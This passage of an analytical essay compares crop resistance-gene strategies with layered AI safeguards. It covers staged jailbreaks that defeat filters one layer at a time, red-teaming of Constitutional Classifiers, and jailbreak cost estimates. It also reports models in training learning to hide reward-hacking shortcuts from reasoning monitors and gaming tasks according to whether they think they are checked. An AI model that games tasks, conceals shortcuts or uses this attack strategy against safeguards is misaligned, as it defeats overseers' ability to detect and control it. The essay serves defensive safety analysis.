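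No strain overcame the weak or late-acting genes in 30 years, but these genes protected crops poorly because ordinary strains grew almost as well on the resistant variety as on the susceptible one. Strains quickly overcame the strong genes that became active early, and those genes then gave poor protection too.

The exception was a middle range of activation times, which appeared mainly when adaptation carried a large fitness cost. The researchers set this cost at 50%, so an adapted strain infected only half as well as an ordinary one on plants without active resistance. At that cost, genes that cut infection by more than 60% and became active between about day 30 and day 80 gave good protection even though the fungus had overcome them. Ordinary strains infected many plants before the gene became active, so the adapted strains it later favoured had fewer healthy plants left to infect. With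 no fitness cost, this range disappeared.

The model doesn't fit every real gene. As Rimbaud and colleagues point out, trials have put the effect of several adult-plant genes against leaf rust at 80–90%, and the simulations predict that genes this strong will fail quickly. That fits *Lr13*, which failed in Manitou, but not *Lr34*, which still works. One possible explanation is that *Lr34* encodes a transporter protein, whereas a typical major gene encodes a receptor. The simulations couldn't test this because they used the same mutation probability for every gene.

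### When a fitness cost is large enough

The fitness values in that model also show roughly how large a fitness cost must be to stop an adapted strain from spreading. Suppose resistant plants receive a share *p* of the spores, the resistance cuts an ordinary strain's reproduction by a fraction *r*, and adaptation cuts reproduction on susceptible plants by a fraction *c*. If spores mix evenly between fields and the resistance is active all season, the adapted strain spreads only when *p* × *r* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *c*.

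With resistant plants on two thirds of the land, the cost must be at least twice the effect of the gene. A 10% cost is enough to protect a gene that cuts reproduction by 5%, while a gene that cuts it by 30% needs a cost of 60%. No cost can protect a gene that cuts reproduction by more than half, because a strain can't lose more than all of its reproduction. Fitness costs and weak selection therefore work best together, and a cost that permanently protects a weak gene may do almost nothing to protect a strong one.

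Even a large fitness cost may not make resistance durable. Bourget, Chaumont and Sapoukhina (2013), in *Timing of Pathogen Adaptation to a Multicomponent Treatment*, modelled how long it takes a pathogen to produce an adapted mutant and for that mutant to reach a protected host. They concluded that durability "should not systematically be identified with mutation cost", because it also depends on how fast the pathogen grows and how readily it moves between hosts. In their simulations, a pathogen that grew fast and moved readily adapted soon, whatever the share of protected hosts.

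### An attacker who needs only one success

Weak selection protects crops because an adapted strain has to outgrow its rivals before it does much harm, and a strain with a 5% advantage needs 276 generations to do that. An attacker who plans may need only one success against an AI system, and anyone can then copy the working jailbreak in seconds. Jailbreaks also don't compete with each other the way rust strains compete for healthy leaves, so an old jailbreak doesn't hold back a new one.

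A partial safeguard therefore protects much less than partial resistance does. If a rust pustule would normally give rise to eight new ones, resistance that stops 90% of infections reduces that to 0.8, and the epidemic dies out. If an output filter stops 90% of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that all of *n* attempts fail is 0.9ⁿ. That is about 10% for 22 attempts, so someone who tries 22 times has about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. Reaching the same chance takes about 230 attempts against a filter that stops 99%, and about 2,300 against one that stops 99.9%. An AI system running its own search could easily make that many attempts.

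There are good objections to this calculation. Real attempts aren't independent. A filter might let through every version of one request in ten and block every version of the other nine. It would also stop 90% of attempts on average, but someone who wanted one of the blocked answers could try 22 or 2,000 times and get nothing. Partial help may also be worthless. An answer that gets past the filter might leave out the one step the attacker couldn't work out alone, and a novice might not notice that the answer was wrong.

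Repeated attempts also expose the attacker. Suppose each blocked attempt carries a 20% chance that the developer closes the account. Even an attacker who never gives up then has only about a 36% chance of succeeding before losing the account. With three accounts, the chance rises to about 73%, so this protection depends heavily on how hard it is to open more accounts.

These objections are right that 22 is not a realistic forecast, but I would not expect them to restore the protection that crops get.

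 Dependence between attempts can help an attacker as well as hurt, because each refusal can improve the next attempt.

Fitness costs also protect less against people. A rust strain carries its mutation all the time, so it loses ground to ordinary strains on susceptible plants, where the mutation is useless. An attacker can keep a jailbreak for when it is needed, with no disadvantage in between. The closest AI counterpart to a fitness cost is probably a loss of quality. If a jailbreak disguises a request so heavily that the model answers it badly, everyone who uses the jailbreak gets worse answers every time.

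The benefit of a slower epidemic carries over best to AI safeguards when the attacker searches blindly. If a developer limits users to a tenth as many attempts, a blind attacker should find about a tenth as many successes, but an expert who plans each attempt loses a smaller share.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a harder case, because it can produce behaviour that evades a safeguard without anyone planning it. A model writes many answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The scoring resembles selection acting on a population of spores, with the varied answers in place of the spores.

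The resemblance is mathematical as well. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, showed that the average level of a trait in a model's answers changes according to the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. When the trait is a fixed property of each answer, the equation is

change in average trait = Cov(*ω*, trait),

where *ω* is the factor by which a training step changes the probability of an answer, and Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. For example, if 10% of answers flatter the user and a training step makes each of those answers 1.2 times as likely, flattery rises to 12%. The reward doesn't have to mention flattery, as long as flattering answers tend to score well for some other reason.

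In one experiment, the researchers trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic and rewarded only correct answers. Each question came with a hint from a supposed user. When at least half the training hints were right, the model later followed almost every hint in a test where all the hints were wrong. When only 10% or 25% of the training hints were right, the effect of a wrong hint stayed near zero. Summing the covariances over training predicted the final change to within 0.033 on average in every condition.

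Reinforcement learning can't reward what a model never does. In simpler simulations by Soubki and colleagues, a trait that appeared in no answers could not spread, even if it would have come with high reward. This limit is much tighter for models than for rust. The arithmetic training used 12,800 answers (128 per step for 100 steps), so a behaviour that occurred once in a million answers would have had about a 1% chance of appearing at all. Large companies' training runs produce far more answers, but still far fewer than 10¹⁵. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning often works by selecting among strategies that a model has already learned from earlier training data, much as a new resistance gene can favour virulent strains that already exist.

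### Google's accidental penalty

In a training run at Google, such selection worked against a safeguard. Developers monitor a model's reasoning partly to catch it taking shortcuts, earning a high score without doing the task as intended. During this run, a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) shows that open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

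Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions also rose by 26%, according to a passage of the report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). In a comparable run where the penalty could not reach the reasoning, the model discussed shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change in how often it discussed them. The penalized run was small and not part of any production model, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger runs.

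Silent shortcuts already made up 11.2% of the total at the start, so their spread didn't depend on a rare mutation. Over the run, the ratio of silent to openly discussed shortcuts grew about 4.5-fold. If silent shortcuts had started at one in a million, the same growth would have left them at about 4.5 in a million, and probably nobody would have noticed. As with virulence, how common a trait is at the start can matter as much as how strongly selection favours it.

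The lessons about selection therefore apply better to reinforcement learning than to a human attacker. A developer can measure how often a model already evades a monitor before training begins, much as a plant pathologist looks for virulent strains before breeders release a resistance gene. Fitness costs should also discourage evasion. If evading the monitor makes a model's answers worse, those answers lose reward at every training step, just as a rust strain weakened by its mutation reproduces less in every generation.

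The trade-off that Rimbaud and colleagues found also has a counterpart in AI training. The more heavily a developer penalises whatever a monitor detects, the more strongly training favours behaviour that the monitor misses. Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty from the reward when an answer shows an unwanted trait. Google's experience is a reason for caution, because the penalty acts on what the scoring program can detect, which may not be the trait itself.

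Developers can monitor a model's reasoning and keep the results out of the reward. Breeders have no equivalent option, because a resistance gene can't protect a field without exposing the pathogen to selection. Google already avoids penalising what its models write in their reasoning, and *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the accidental run as an example of why. Keeping monitoring results out of the reward removes the direct selection for hiding shortcuts, though a habit of not mentioning them could still spread if it happened to coincide with high reward.

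Varied training may bring another problem by favouring general strategies. When the simulated farmers in the wheat model alternated a variety carrying a major gene with one carrying a strong adult-plant gene, the strain that could infect both did best. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) similarly predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied reinforcement learning favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward for its own sake.

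The comparison with crops gets weaker once training has produced a model that takes oversight into account. The Alignment Forum post *why do models task game* reports that whether DeepSeek v4 Pro games a task depends partly on whether it believes anyone is checking and how capable it believes the grader is. Selection without foresight may have produced that behaviour, but a model that adjusts to its beliefs about its monitors has something in common with an attacker who plans.

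## How a planning attacker can defeat layers one at a time

Planning helps an attacker most against a system with several layers. A pathogen that needs three mutations must acquire all three together, unless having one or two already gives it an advantage. An attacker facing three layers can work on one first and save the result, even though it doesn't yet produce a harmful answer.

Three kinds of search differ in the information they use:

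- Undirected search uses no feedback. Each attempt is a new random variation, whatever happened to the earlier ones.
- Guided search uses feedback on success. It keeps the variations that did best and changes them further, much as selection keeps the strains that reproduce.
- Planned search uses a model of the defence. The attacker works out what the layers are, makes getting past each one a subgoal and looks for a way to test it.

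Guided search depends on feedback that shows partial progress. If a system gives the same refusal to every failed attempt, the attacker can't tell an attempt that passed two layers from one that passed none, so guided search does no better than undirected search. A planner can create the missing feedback, for example by building a copy of the system and practising on its parts.

### From multiplication to addition

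Suppose a system has *n* layers, and a random attempt gets past layer *i* with probability *pᵢ*, independently of the other layers. The chance of getting past all of them is *P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *pₙ*. If the attacker sees only whether the whole attempt worked, the expected number of attempts needed to succeed, *E*, satisfies *E* = 1 + (1 − *P*)*E*, because a failed attempt leaves the attacker at the start. So *E* = 1/*P*, the product of 1/*pᵢ* over all layers.

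Suppose the attacker can see which layer stopped each attempt and can change the part of the attack aimed at that layer without changing the rest. Getting past the first layer takes about 1/*p*₁ attempts. The attacker keeps that solution, needs about 1/*p*₂ more attempts to get past the second layer, and repeats this for each remaining layer. The expected total is the sum of the 1/*pᵢ* terms instead of their product.

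If three layers each let through one attempt in a thousand, an attacker who has to beat them all at once needs about a billion attempts, while one who can beat them one at a time needs about 3,000. At one attempt per second, that is about 32 years compared with 50 minutes. A fourth layer of the same quality would raise the first number to a trillion but the second only to 4,000.

This calculation applies ordinary probability to an invented system. It assumes that the attacker gets separate feedback on each layer and that the separate solutions still work when combined. The table shows how the total changes when the attacker gets feedback on only some layers, or when the layers share a weakness.

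| What the attacker can do | Expected attempts |
|---|---|
| See only whether the whole attack worked | 1 billion |
| Test one of the three layers separately | About 1 million |
| Test two of the three separately | 3,000 |
| Test all three separately | 3,000 |
| See only whether the whole attack worked, when one attempt in 100,000 exploits a weakness that all three layers share | About 100,000 |

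An attacker who can test two of the three layers separately does as well as one who can test all three separately. Once the attacker has solved those two, only the last layer can still block the attack, so the overall result shows whether the attacker has got past it. A developer therefore gains nothing in this calculation by hiding only one of the three layers.

Shared weaknesses can make extra layers nearly worthless, even if the developer hides everything. In the extreme case, whatever gets past one layer gets past all of them, and the attacker needs only 1,000 attempts. The rust fungus has a similar shortcut when one deletion removes several proteins the plant would have recognised.

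If solutions don't combine well, the attacker's task gets harder, but perhaps by less than a developer would hope. Suppose only one combination in a thousand works. An attacker who started again after each failure would need about three million attempts. An attacker who kept solutions could instead use 30,000 attempts to collect ten for each layer, then try all 1,000 combinations. If the combinations succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is about 63%.

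### Single-gene varieties as stepping stones

A stepping stone is a variety or system protected by only one component of a defence, so an attacker can overcome that component separately. A pathogen can't build a stepping stone, but farmers sometimes provide one by accident. If they grow a variety with only one of a pyramid's genes, a strain that overcomes that gene can spread there, and its descendants need only the remaining mutations to infect the pyramid.

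French vineyards are a current example. Downy mildew, caused by the fungus-like organism *Plasmopara viticola*, is one of two diseases that account for almost 80% of pesticide use on French vines. Since 2018, growers have been able to plant varieties that combine two resistance genes, *Rpv1* and *Rpv3*. That year, France also authorised older varieties that carry only *Rpv3*.

In *Combining Single-Gene-Resistant and Pyramided Cultivars of Perennial Crops in Agricultural Landscapes*, Zaffaroni, Papaïx and colleagues (2024) simulated growing pyramided vines alone, with single-gene vines in the same fields, and with single-gene vines in different fields. Adding single-gene vines put the pyramid's durability at risk, especially when mutations were rare. Field size made no difference over a wide range of mutation probabilities and fitness costs.

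*Towards pesticide-sparing agricultural mosaics* (Fabre, Miclot and colleagues, 2024), by the same team, reports more detailed results from a simulated landscape of 400 one-hectare fields. When the mutation probability was low, even a small proportion of single-gene vines undermined the pyramid. The strategies differed much less when it was high. This matches the arithmetic above. If each mutation has a probability of around one in 10⁸, a double mutant is very unlikely to appear in a season, so the pathogen gains a lot from acquiring the mutations one at a time. It gains little from doing so if the probability is around one in 10⁴, because a double mutant is almost certain to appear anyway.

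However, the hybrid strategies did about as well as pyramids alone if virulence greatly reduced a strain's fitness on every vine, including those where it needed that virulence, because single mutants were then slow to establish even on single-gene vines. If virulence reduced fitness only on vines where it was unnecessary, pyramids alone did better. The hybrid strategies didn't beat pyramids alone in any combination of settings. In Zaffaroni's earlier simulations, sexual reproduction didn't change which strategy was best either.

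The model leaves out weather, and the mutation probabilities and fitness costs are largely unknown, so growers can't tell from it how much they should worry. Single-gene vines were also rare in France in 2023. Growers had planted 2,280 hectares of resistant varieties, and about half of these plantings had both genes, while 1% had only *Rpv3* and 1.3% had only *Rpv1*. But some hybrid grapes grown in Europe before the Second World War already had *Rpv3*, so the pathogen had encountered it long before the pyramid.

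In 2024, severe downy mildew appeared in three vineyards in southeastern France planted with Artaban, one of the two-gene varieties. According to *Multiple geographic breakdown events of the Rpv1Rpv3.1 pyramided resistance in grapevine*, researchers tested 21 strains from these vineyards and found that 19 could overcome the *Rpv3* resistance (the *Rpv3.1* version), 10 could overcome *Rpv1* and four could overcome the combination. The four were genetically distinct and came from two vineyards, which suggests that the pathogen had adapted more than once.

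These figures also give an example of solutions that fail to combine. Of the 21 strains, 19 overcame one gene and 10 overcame the other, so at least eight must have overcome both genes separately. Only four overcame the pair, so at least four strains could defeat each gene on its own but not the two together. Perhaps each gene still gave a little protection against those strains, and the combined protection was enough to stop them.

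Nobody knows in which order the strains acquired their virulence, so the outbreak doesn't show that stepping stones caused the breakdown. But if most of the local pathogen population could already overcome *Rpv3.1*, the joint-mutation argument no longer applied to Artaban, which was protected mainly by *Rpv1*.

Growers can at least agree not to plant varieties with only one resistance gene, which let a pathogen overcome the genes one at a time. AI developers have less control, because an attacker can use public models to privately build a system with only one safeguard and practice defeating it.

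### A staged attack on a layered AI system

In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) tested whether attackers can defeat AI safeguards in stages. They built a system from public models, with an input filter, a mid-sized language model and an output filter. They favoured the defender by setting the filters strictly enough to refuse 15% of harmless requests, far more than most services could tolerate. The harmful requests they tested had no innocent uses, and they counted an attack as successful only if a grading model gave the answer the highest harmfulness score.

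They first tried three existing attacks that made no adjustment for the filters. The strongest of these got nothing past the best version of the system, even with 40 tries per request. They then developed a separate solution for each component and combined the solutions into one attack. They tested this approach with two levels of access:

- When the attackers could see which component had blocked each attempt, the best combined attack succeeded on 71% of requests. Developing it took 507 hours of computing on H100s, a type of high-end AI chip.
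- When they instead developed the solutions for the filters on a stand-in system and then used them on the target, the attack succeeded on 33% of requests. This took only 15 chip-hours.

If an H100 rents for $3 an hour, the computing for these attacks costs about $1,500 and $45. Those sums would hardly deter a serious attacker, although they exclude the researchers' time and skill.

The 33% probably overstates what an attacker could do without access to the target's components. To save time, McKenzie and colleagues chose the most promising solutions by checking them against the target's individual filters. An outsider would have to test them on the whole system, which the researchers think would work but did not try. Their output filters also checked only complete answers. Many services filter answers as the model writes them, which would have stopped the stand-in version.

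The experiment doesn't measure the gap between multiplication and addition either. The staged attack was aimed at the filters, but the attack that scored 0% wasn't, so much of the rise from 0% to 71% may come from attacking the filters deliberately. To isolate the value of separate feedback, the researchers would have had to run the same search guided only by the overall result.

The combined solutions did interfere with each other. Against the language model alone, the staged attack did worse than the strongest existing attack, so getting past the filters made it less effective against the model, but not by enough to save the system. McKenzie and colleagues also found vulnerabilities in Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, two leading commercial models of 2025, by attacking their safeguards component by component. The approach therefore isn't limited to small research systems, though the success rates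 measured on those systems may not carry over to commercial ones.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has invited hundreds of people to attack its layers and offered rewards for success. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) put an input filter and an output filter around a Claude model that already had refusal training. They trained the filters on examples that language models generated from a "constitution", a list of rules about permitted and forbidden content. The output filter scores an answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway.

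Developers testing a prototype safeguard offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that could get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours red-teaming it (attacking a system with permission, to find its weaknesses). None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions in even half the detail that a model without safeguards gave. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it useless as a product. Compared with having no safeguard, a later version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%.

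In February 2025, Anthropic opened a protected model to the public for a week. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get detailed answers to eight questions. Nobody got all eight answers in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

These participants had help that real attackers lack, because an automatic grader told them whether an answer was detailed enough. Anthropic points out that someone who wanted to use the information could find this out only by following the instructions. This could matter a great deal in a harmful project with several steps. As with layers, the chances of success multiply if the attacker can't check each step, whereas the attempts add up if they can. Sharma and colleagues sketched a model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a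 detailed answer at each step. A novice who couldn't recognise a bad answer would have about a 0.6% chance of getting detailed answers for all ten steps of a project. An expert who could recognise one and ask again would need only about 17 attempts in total, so safeguards that stop a novice might barely slow the expert down.

Sharma and colleagues also measured what each layer contributed, using a sample of the red-teamers' prompts. The prompts succeeded about 16% of the time on a model without refusal training, 14% with refusal training, 2% with the input filter added and 0.5% with both filters. The output filter stopped three quarters of the attacks that passed the other layers. But the red-teamers had written those prompts against the full system, and nobody adjusted them for each partial version, so the results don't show how hard each layer would be to defeat separately.

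Later testing found a weakness in how the filters were divided: the input filter saw only the request, and the output filter saw only the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that disguised the request from one filter and the answer from the other. The disguises also made the model perform worse, with one attack reducing a Claude model's score on a difficult science test from 74% to 49% and another reducing it to 32%. The researchers note that the gap between those two scores suggests attackers could find disguises that weaken the model less.

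They responded with an exchange filter, which judges the answer together with the request. They then reduced the computation it needed in two steps. First, they screened all traffic with a small filter and sent only suspicious exchanges to a larger one. Then they replaced the small filter with a probe, a simple calculation on the activations that the main model already produces. The table compares the four versions. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got the model to answer at least six of eight test questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

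| Version | Computing cost (separate filters = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per million attempts | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange filter | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small filter, then larger filter | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and filter together | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

According to Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the final version adds about 1% to the cost of running the main model. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts on it and found one high-risk vulnerability. No attack got the model to answer all eight questions in sufficient detail, so the paper reports no universal jailbreak. That vulnerability would count as universal under a looser definition that requires success on most questions.

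The robustness figures are based on few vulnerabilities. Red-teamers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in the separate filters in 695,000 attempts, and two in the exchange filter in 226,000. If the two designs were equally good, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the exchange filter about a quarter of the time. Pooling the three newer versions, which had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, gives stronger evidence. Chance would produce a difference at least that large only about 5% of the time, although the questions, rewards and protected models also varied between tests.

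Another reason for caution is that experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the version with a small and a larger filter, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The programme's participants had made 569,000 attempts on that version without finding one.

The final version is also less layered than it looks. If the probe's score stays below a threshold, the exchange goes through without reaching the larger filter. An attacker therefore has to fool either the probe or the later combined judgement, but not both. If each missed one attack in a thousand, about two in a thousand would get through, compared with one in a million if both had to approve every exchange and their errors were independent.

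Cunningham and colleagues reduce this problem by setting the probe's threshold low, so that it escalates about 5.5% of traffic, roughly 110 times as much as the system finally refuses. Running the larger filter on everything would raise the compute overhead from 3.5 to roughly 50 on the table's scale. That might be worthwhile for the most dangerous subjects, but it would also mean readjusting the filters to keep refusals low.

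### Hiding the layers

McKenzie and colleagues recommend that refusals look the same and take the same time whichever layer produced them. When they wrote, Claude Opus 4's responses showed which component had blocked a request, and attackers could infer it for GPT-5. Hiding this information removes the attacker's feedback on each separate layer. In the three-layer example, it would raise the number of attempts needed from 3,000 back to a billion, provided the attacker had no other way to test a layer.

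This has some drawbacks. Users whose harmless requests are refused learn less about what went wrong. Response times are also harder to equalise in a system that saves money by skipping its larger filter most of the time. An artificial delay might help, but it would slow the service for everyone.

The bigger problem is that attackers can practise elsewhere, as the 33% success rate from the stand-in system shows. This also makes account enforcement less useful. An attacker who works through the layers on the real system produces a long record of blocked attempts, and the developer may close the account before they finish. The stand-in attack needed the real system only for its final 40 tries per request.

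Hiding which layer blocked a request therefore works much better if the components are private too. McKenzie and colleagues advise developers not to release their filters or closely related ones, and not to offer them as public moderation services. They also suggest training filters on private data or building them from unreleased models, so that they differ from anything an attacker can obtain. The filters in their stand-in used a different underlying model from the target's and much simpler instructions, so keeping only the exact filter secret may not be enough.

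*Mosaics, mixtures, rotations or pyramiding* recommends pyramiding resistance genes in a crop only if pathogens haven't already overcome those genes elsewhere. By analogy, a company shouldn't use the output filter from its best-protected model as the only safeguard on a cheaper product. Attackers could use the clear feedback there to learn to defeat the filter, and would then have only the other layers left to defeat on the best-protected model.

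### Joint judgement and different weaknesses

When separate filters check the request and the answer, a planning attacker can solve two smaller problems one at a time, disguising the request and disguising the answer. An exchange filter checks both together, so the attacker has to solve them as a single problem.

But judging the request and answer together has a drawback, which led McKenzie and colleagues to avoid it in their own system. An exchange filter, which reads both, is exposed to the attacker's text, so an input that fools the input filter might fool it as well. An output filter is harder to fool because it doesn't read that text directly, but it can miss harmful answers that look harmless out of context and that an exchange filter would catch.

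The red-teaming results favour the exchange filter, but not conclusively. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an exchange filter could also complement an output filter, but they chose the simpler design, so their red-teaming doesn't show how much using both would help.

Layers with different weaknesses address the case in the last row of the earlier table, where one attack defeats every layer at once. The probe and the text filter in Anthropic's final version seem to differ in this way. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, their scores agreed less closely than the scores of two text filters. Averaging the probe's score with a text filter's also stopped more attacks than averaging the scores of the two text filters, even though the probe takes almost no compute to run. Anthropic also says that internal activations are harder for an attacker to manipulate than the model's final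 output.

This is good evidence that the two make different mistakes on existing attacks, but weaker evidence about future attacks, because the exchanges were fixed in advance and nobody had designed them to fool that particular pair. The researchers also chose the weights for each average on the same data they used to measure success, which may inflate the results slightly.

Different methods don't always complement each other well. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) compared several types of detector for prompt injection, in which an attacker tries to override a model's instructions through text fed to it. No type was best in every setting. Adding a score based on the text's structure to a strong detector helped slightly, and only in some settings. Developers therefore need to measure whether two layers fail on different attacks, because layers with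 different designs can still fail on the same ones.

*Pyramiding, alternating or mixing* reports that combinations of drugs or pesticides also delay resistance most reliably when separate genes control resistance to each component. If one change protects against both components, the second adds little.

A planning attacker can still work through layers with different weaknesses one at a time. In the three-layer example, an attacker who can test each layer separately gets through fully independent layers in 3,000 attempts. If the layers all share the same weakness, the attacker needs 1,000 attempts, even when feedback is hidden. A developer needs both independent layers and hidden feedback to bring the number of attempts near a billion.

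### The objection to secrecy

Security engineers have long distrusted defences that depend on secrecy. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Hidden layers seem to violate this principle. If an employee leaked the design, or attackers worked it out from small differences between refusals, an attack would take 3,000 attempts instead of a billion. Secrecy also makes it harder for outside researchers to find flaws before attackers do.

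Kerckhoffs allowed a secret as long as it was easy to replace, and a filter trained on private data meets that condition only in part. The developer can train another filter if the first one leaks, but the new one may have many of the same weaknesses, whereas a new key makes the old key useless.

Developers can use secrecy without relying on it. Hiding which layer blocked an attack has little downside and may force attackers to do much more work, but it would be a mistake to count that extra work as part of the system's basic strength. Sharma and colleagues partly avoided this mistake by describing the system's architecture to their red-teamers. A stricter test would also give trusted outsiders separate access to each layer.

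Developers could then measure how often attacks succeed when the attacker knows the secrets and when the attacker doesn't. These rates were 71% and 33% in McKenzie and colleagues' experiment. A developer who planned around the 33% would be assuming that nobody ever finds out which layer is which.

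## What expert guidance adds to an attack

McKenzie and colleagues' experiment left open how much guidance adds to an attack. Researchers at FAR.AI came closer to measuring this in July 2026, when they compared attacks assembled at random with attacks that an expert assembled from the same parts.

### Random and expert-built attacks

For *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums, which can combine into more than 100 million attacks. The researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random. An experienced red-teamer then specified another 500 by hand, favouring techniques that tend to work in practice and leaving out those that usually fail. Both sets covered the same 23 basic strategies about evenly, so the expert couldn't spend all 500 attempts on one favourite strategy.

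The researchers ran both sets on four commercial models: Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic), GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI), Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) and Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI). The test requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. To count as universal, an attack had to work on at least four of eight requests in a domain, then on at least half of another 24, and finally on at least 75% of the domain's full set of 72.

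| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The raw counts understate the value of guidance because the expert's set was half the size. A candidate from the expert's set was about 12 times as likely to be a universal jailbreak on Grok, and 26 times as likely on Gemini. To find one on Gemini, an attacker would need to try about 56 random combinations on average, but only about two of the expert's.

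The researchers also tried the 360 requests without a jailbreak, ten times each. Grok answered 15 of them at least once, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol answered one each, and Claude answered none. Even the random combinations therefore worked much better than repeating the plain request.

The expert didn't tailor the attacks to any model or domain, so the gap reflects experience the expert already had rather than learning from failure during an attack. Much of that experience seems to have been knowing which techniques to leave out. The expert relied on a small group of techniques that each raised the success rate, while the random combinations often included techniques that did nothing or made the attack worse.

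Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that most of these techniques fail alone and succeed only in combination. This supports the joint-mutation argument only if the right combinations are rare, because a requirement for several parts doesn't otherwise protect a system. On Grok, about one random combination in 16 had enough of the right parts.

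The expert's attacks also worked in more domains. Most universal jailbreaks from the random set worked in only one domain, whereas many of the expert's worked in three or more. Gleave attributes this to people still being better than automated search at spotting a pattern that will generalise.

These numbers call for caution because they depend on a single red-teamer, and another expert might have done better or worse. The automated graders also missed about 24% of the successes that human reviewers recognised. If that rate applies to the strongest attacks, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% on average and fall below the 75% threshold. The true counts may therefore be considerably higher.

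The graders also did not check whether the answers were correct. If jailbreaking made answers worse, that loss of quality would act as a fitness cost. Gleave described an experiment at ETH Zurich in which jailbreaking reduced a model's accuracy on mathematics by up to 92%, and later Anthropic research that found almost no loss in newer models. However, the disguises that got past Anthropic's classifiers made its model noticeably worse, so the loss may depend on how much disguise an attacker needs to get past the safeguards.

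### Whether the expert found new weaknesses

Timm and colleagues also examined whether the expert had found new weaknesses or had exploited the same ones more effectively. They compared how often random attacks and the expert's attacks succeeded on ten pairs of model and domain (Grok and Gemini, in five domains each). The pairs on which random attacks succeeded more often were generally also those on which the expert succeeded more often. The rank correlation was 0.93, where 1 means identical rankings and unrelated rankings average 0.

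The researchers concluded that expert guidance makes attacks more effective against weak points that random search already exposes. The result fits that conclusion, but the study's design made it likely. The expert had the same 67 techniques as the random search, so neither could find a weakness that needed a different technique. The correlation also compares domains rather than individual flaws, so two attacks could both succeed on cyber requests for different reasons.

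It is safer to conclude only that a low-effort random test gives a good idea of where an expert with the same tools will do best. In biology, for example, random search found no universal jailbreak on Grok or Gemini. Both services also blocked more than 80% of plain biological requests before the model began to answer, but no more than 39% of plain requests in any other domain.

A filter in front of the model can't be the whole explanation, though, because GPT-5.6 Sol's service let almost all the plain chemical requests through to the model, and no universal jailbreak worked there either.

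### What the costs mean

If we divide the cost of the random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found, each one cost about $58 on Grok and $278 on Gemini. But an attacker may need only one. The researchers therefore made a second estimate by multiplying roughly three quantities:

cost ≈ price per attempt × candidates tried before one works × attempts per candidate.

They also adjusted it for candidates that were nearly identical. Outside biology, the adjusted figure was $102–206 per domain for Grok and $307–581 for Gemini.

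These figures are for an attacker who tries each candidate on eight requests and drops it if fewer than half work. An attacker who ran the full test of 103 requests on every candidate would pay about five to 11 times as much. Dropping weak candidates early therefore makes even a random search much cheaper. The estimates cover only the price of using the models, for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit.

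The study measured the value of guidance only where attackers need it least. If a random search costs $58, an expert who improves the yield 12-fold can save at most $58. Neither method found anything on the two strongest models, so the results can't show how much guidance would help there.

For those models, the researchers reported that finding a universal jailbreak would probably cost more than $14,200. This estimate uses the rule of three, a statistical rule of thumb. If 0.3% of all combinations were universal jailbreaks, a random sample of 1,000 would still contain none about 5% of the time, since 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. Finding none is therefore compatible with a rate of up to about 0.3%, or 300,000 universal jailbreaks in a pool of 100 million combinations.

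The $14,200 is also an average cost at that rate, so a lucky attacker would pay less. Someone who spent a tenth as much would have roughly a 10% chance of success, which is worrying if many people try. The same figure appears for biology on Grok and Gemini, where random search also found nothing. It depends more on the size of the search than on the strength of any one safeguard.

The expert's 500 failures are more reassuring. They suggest that at most about 0.6% of such attacks would be universal on Claude or GPT, compared with 77% on Grok. The real limit is somewhat higher because many of the 500 resemble each other. The failures are strong evidence that the best safeguards of mid-2026 stopped competent use of known techniques, but *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* warns that the result is "not a certificate of safety".

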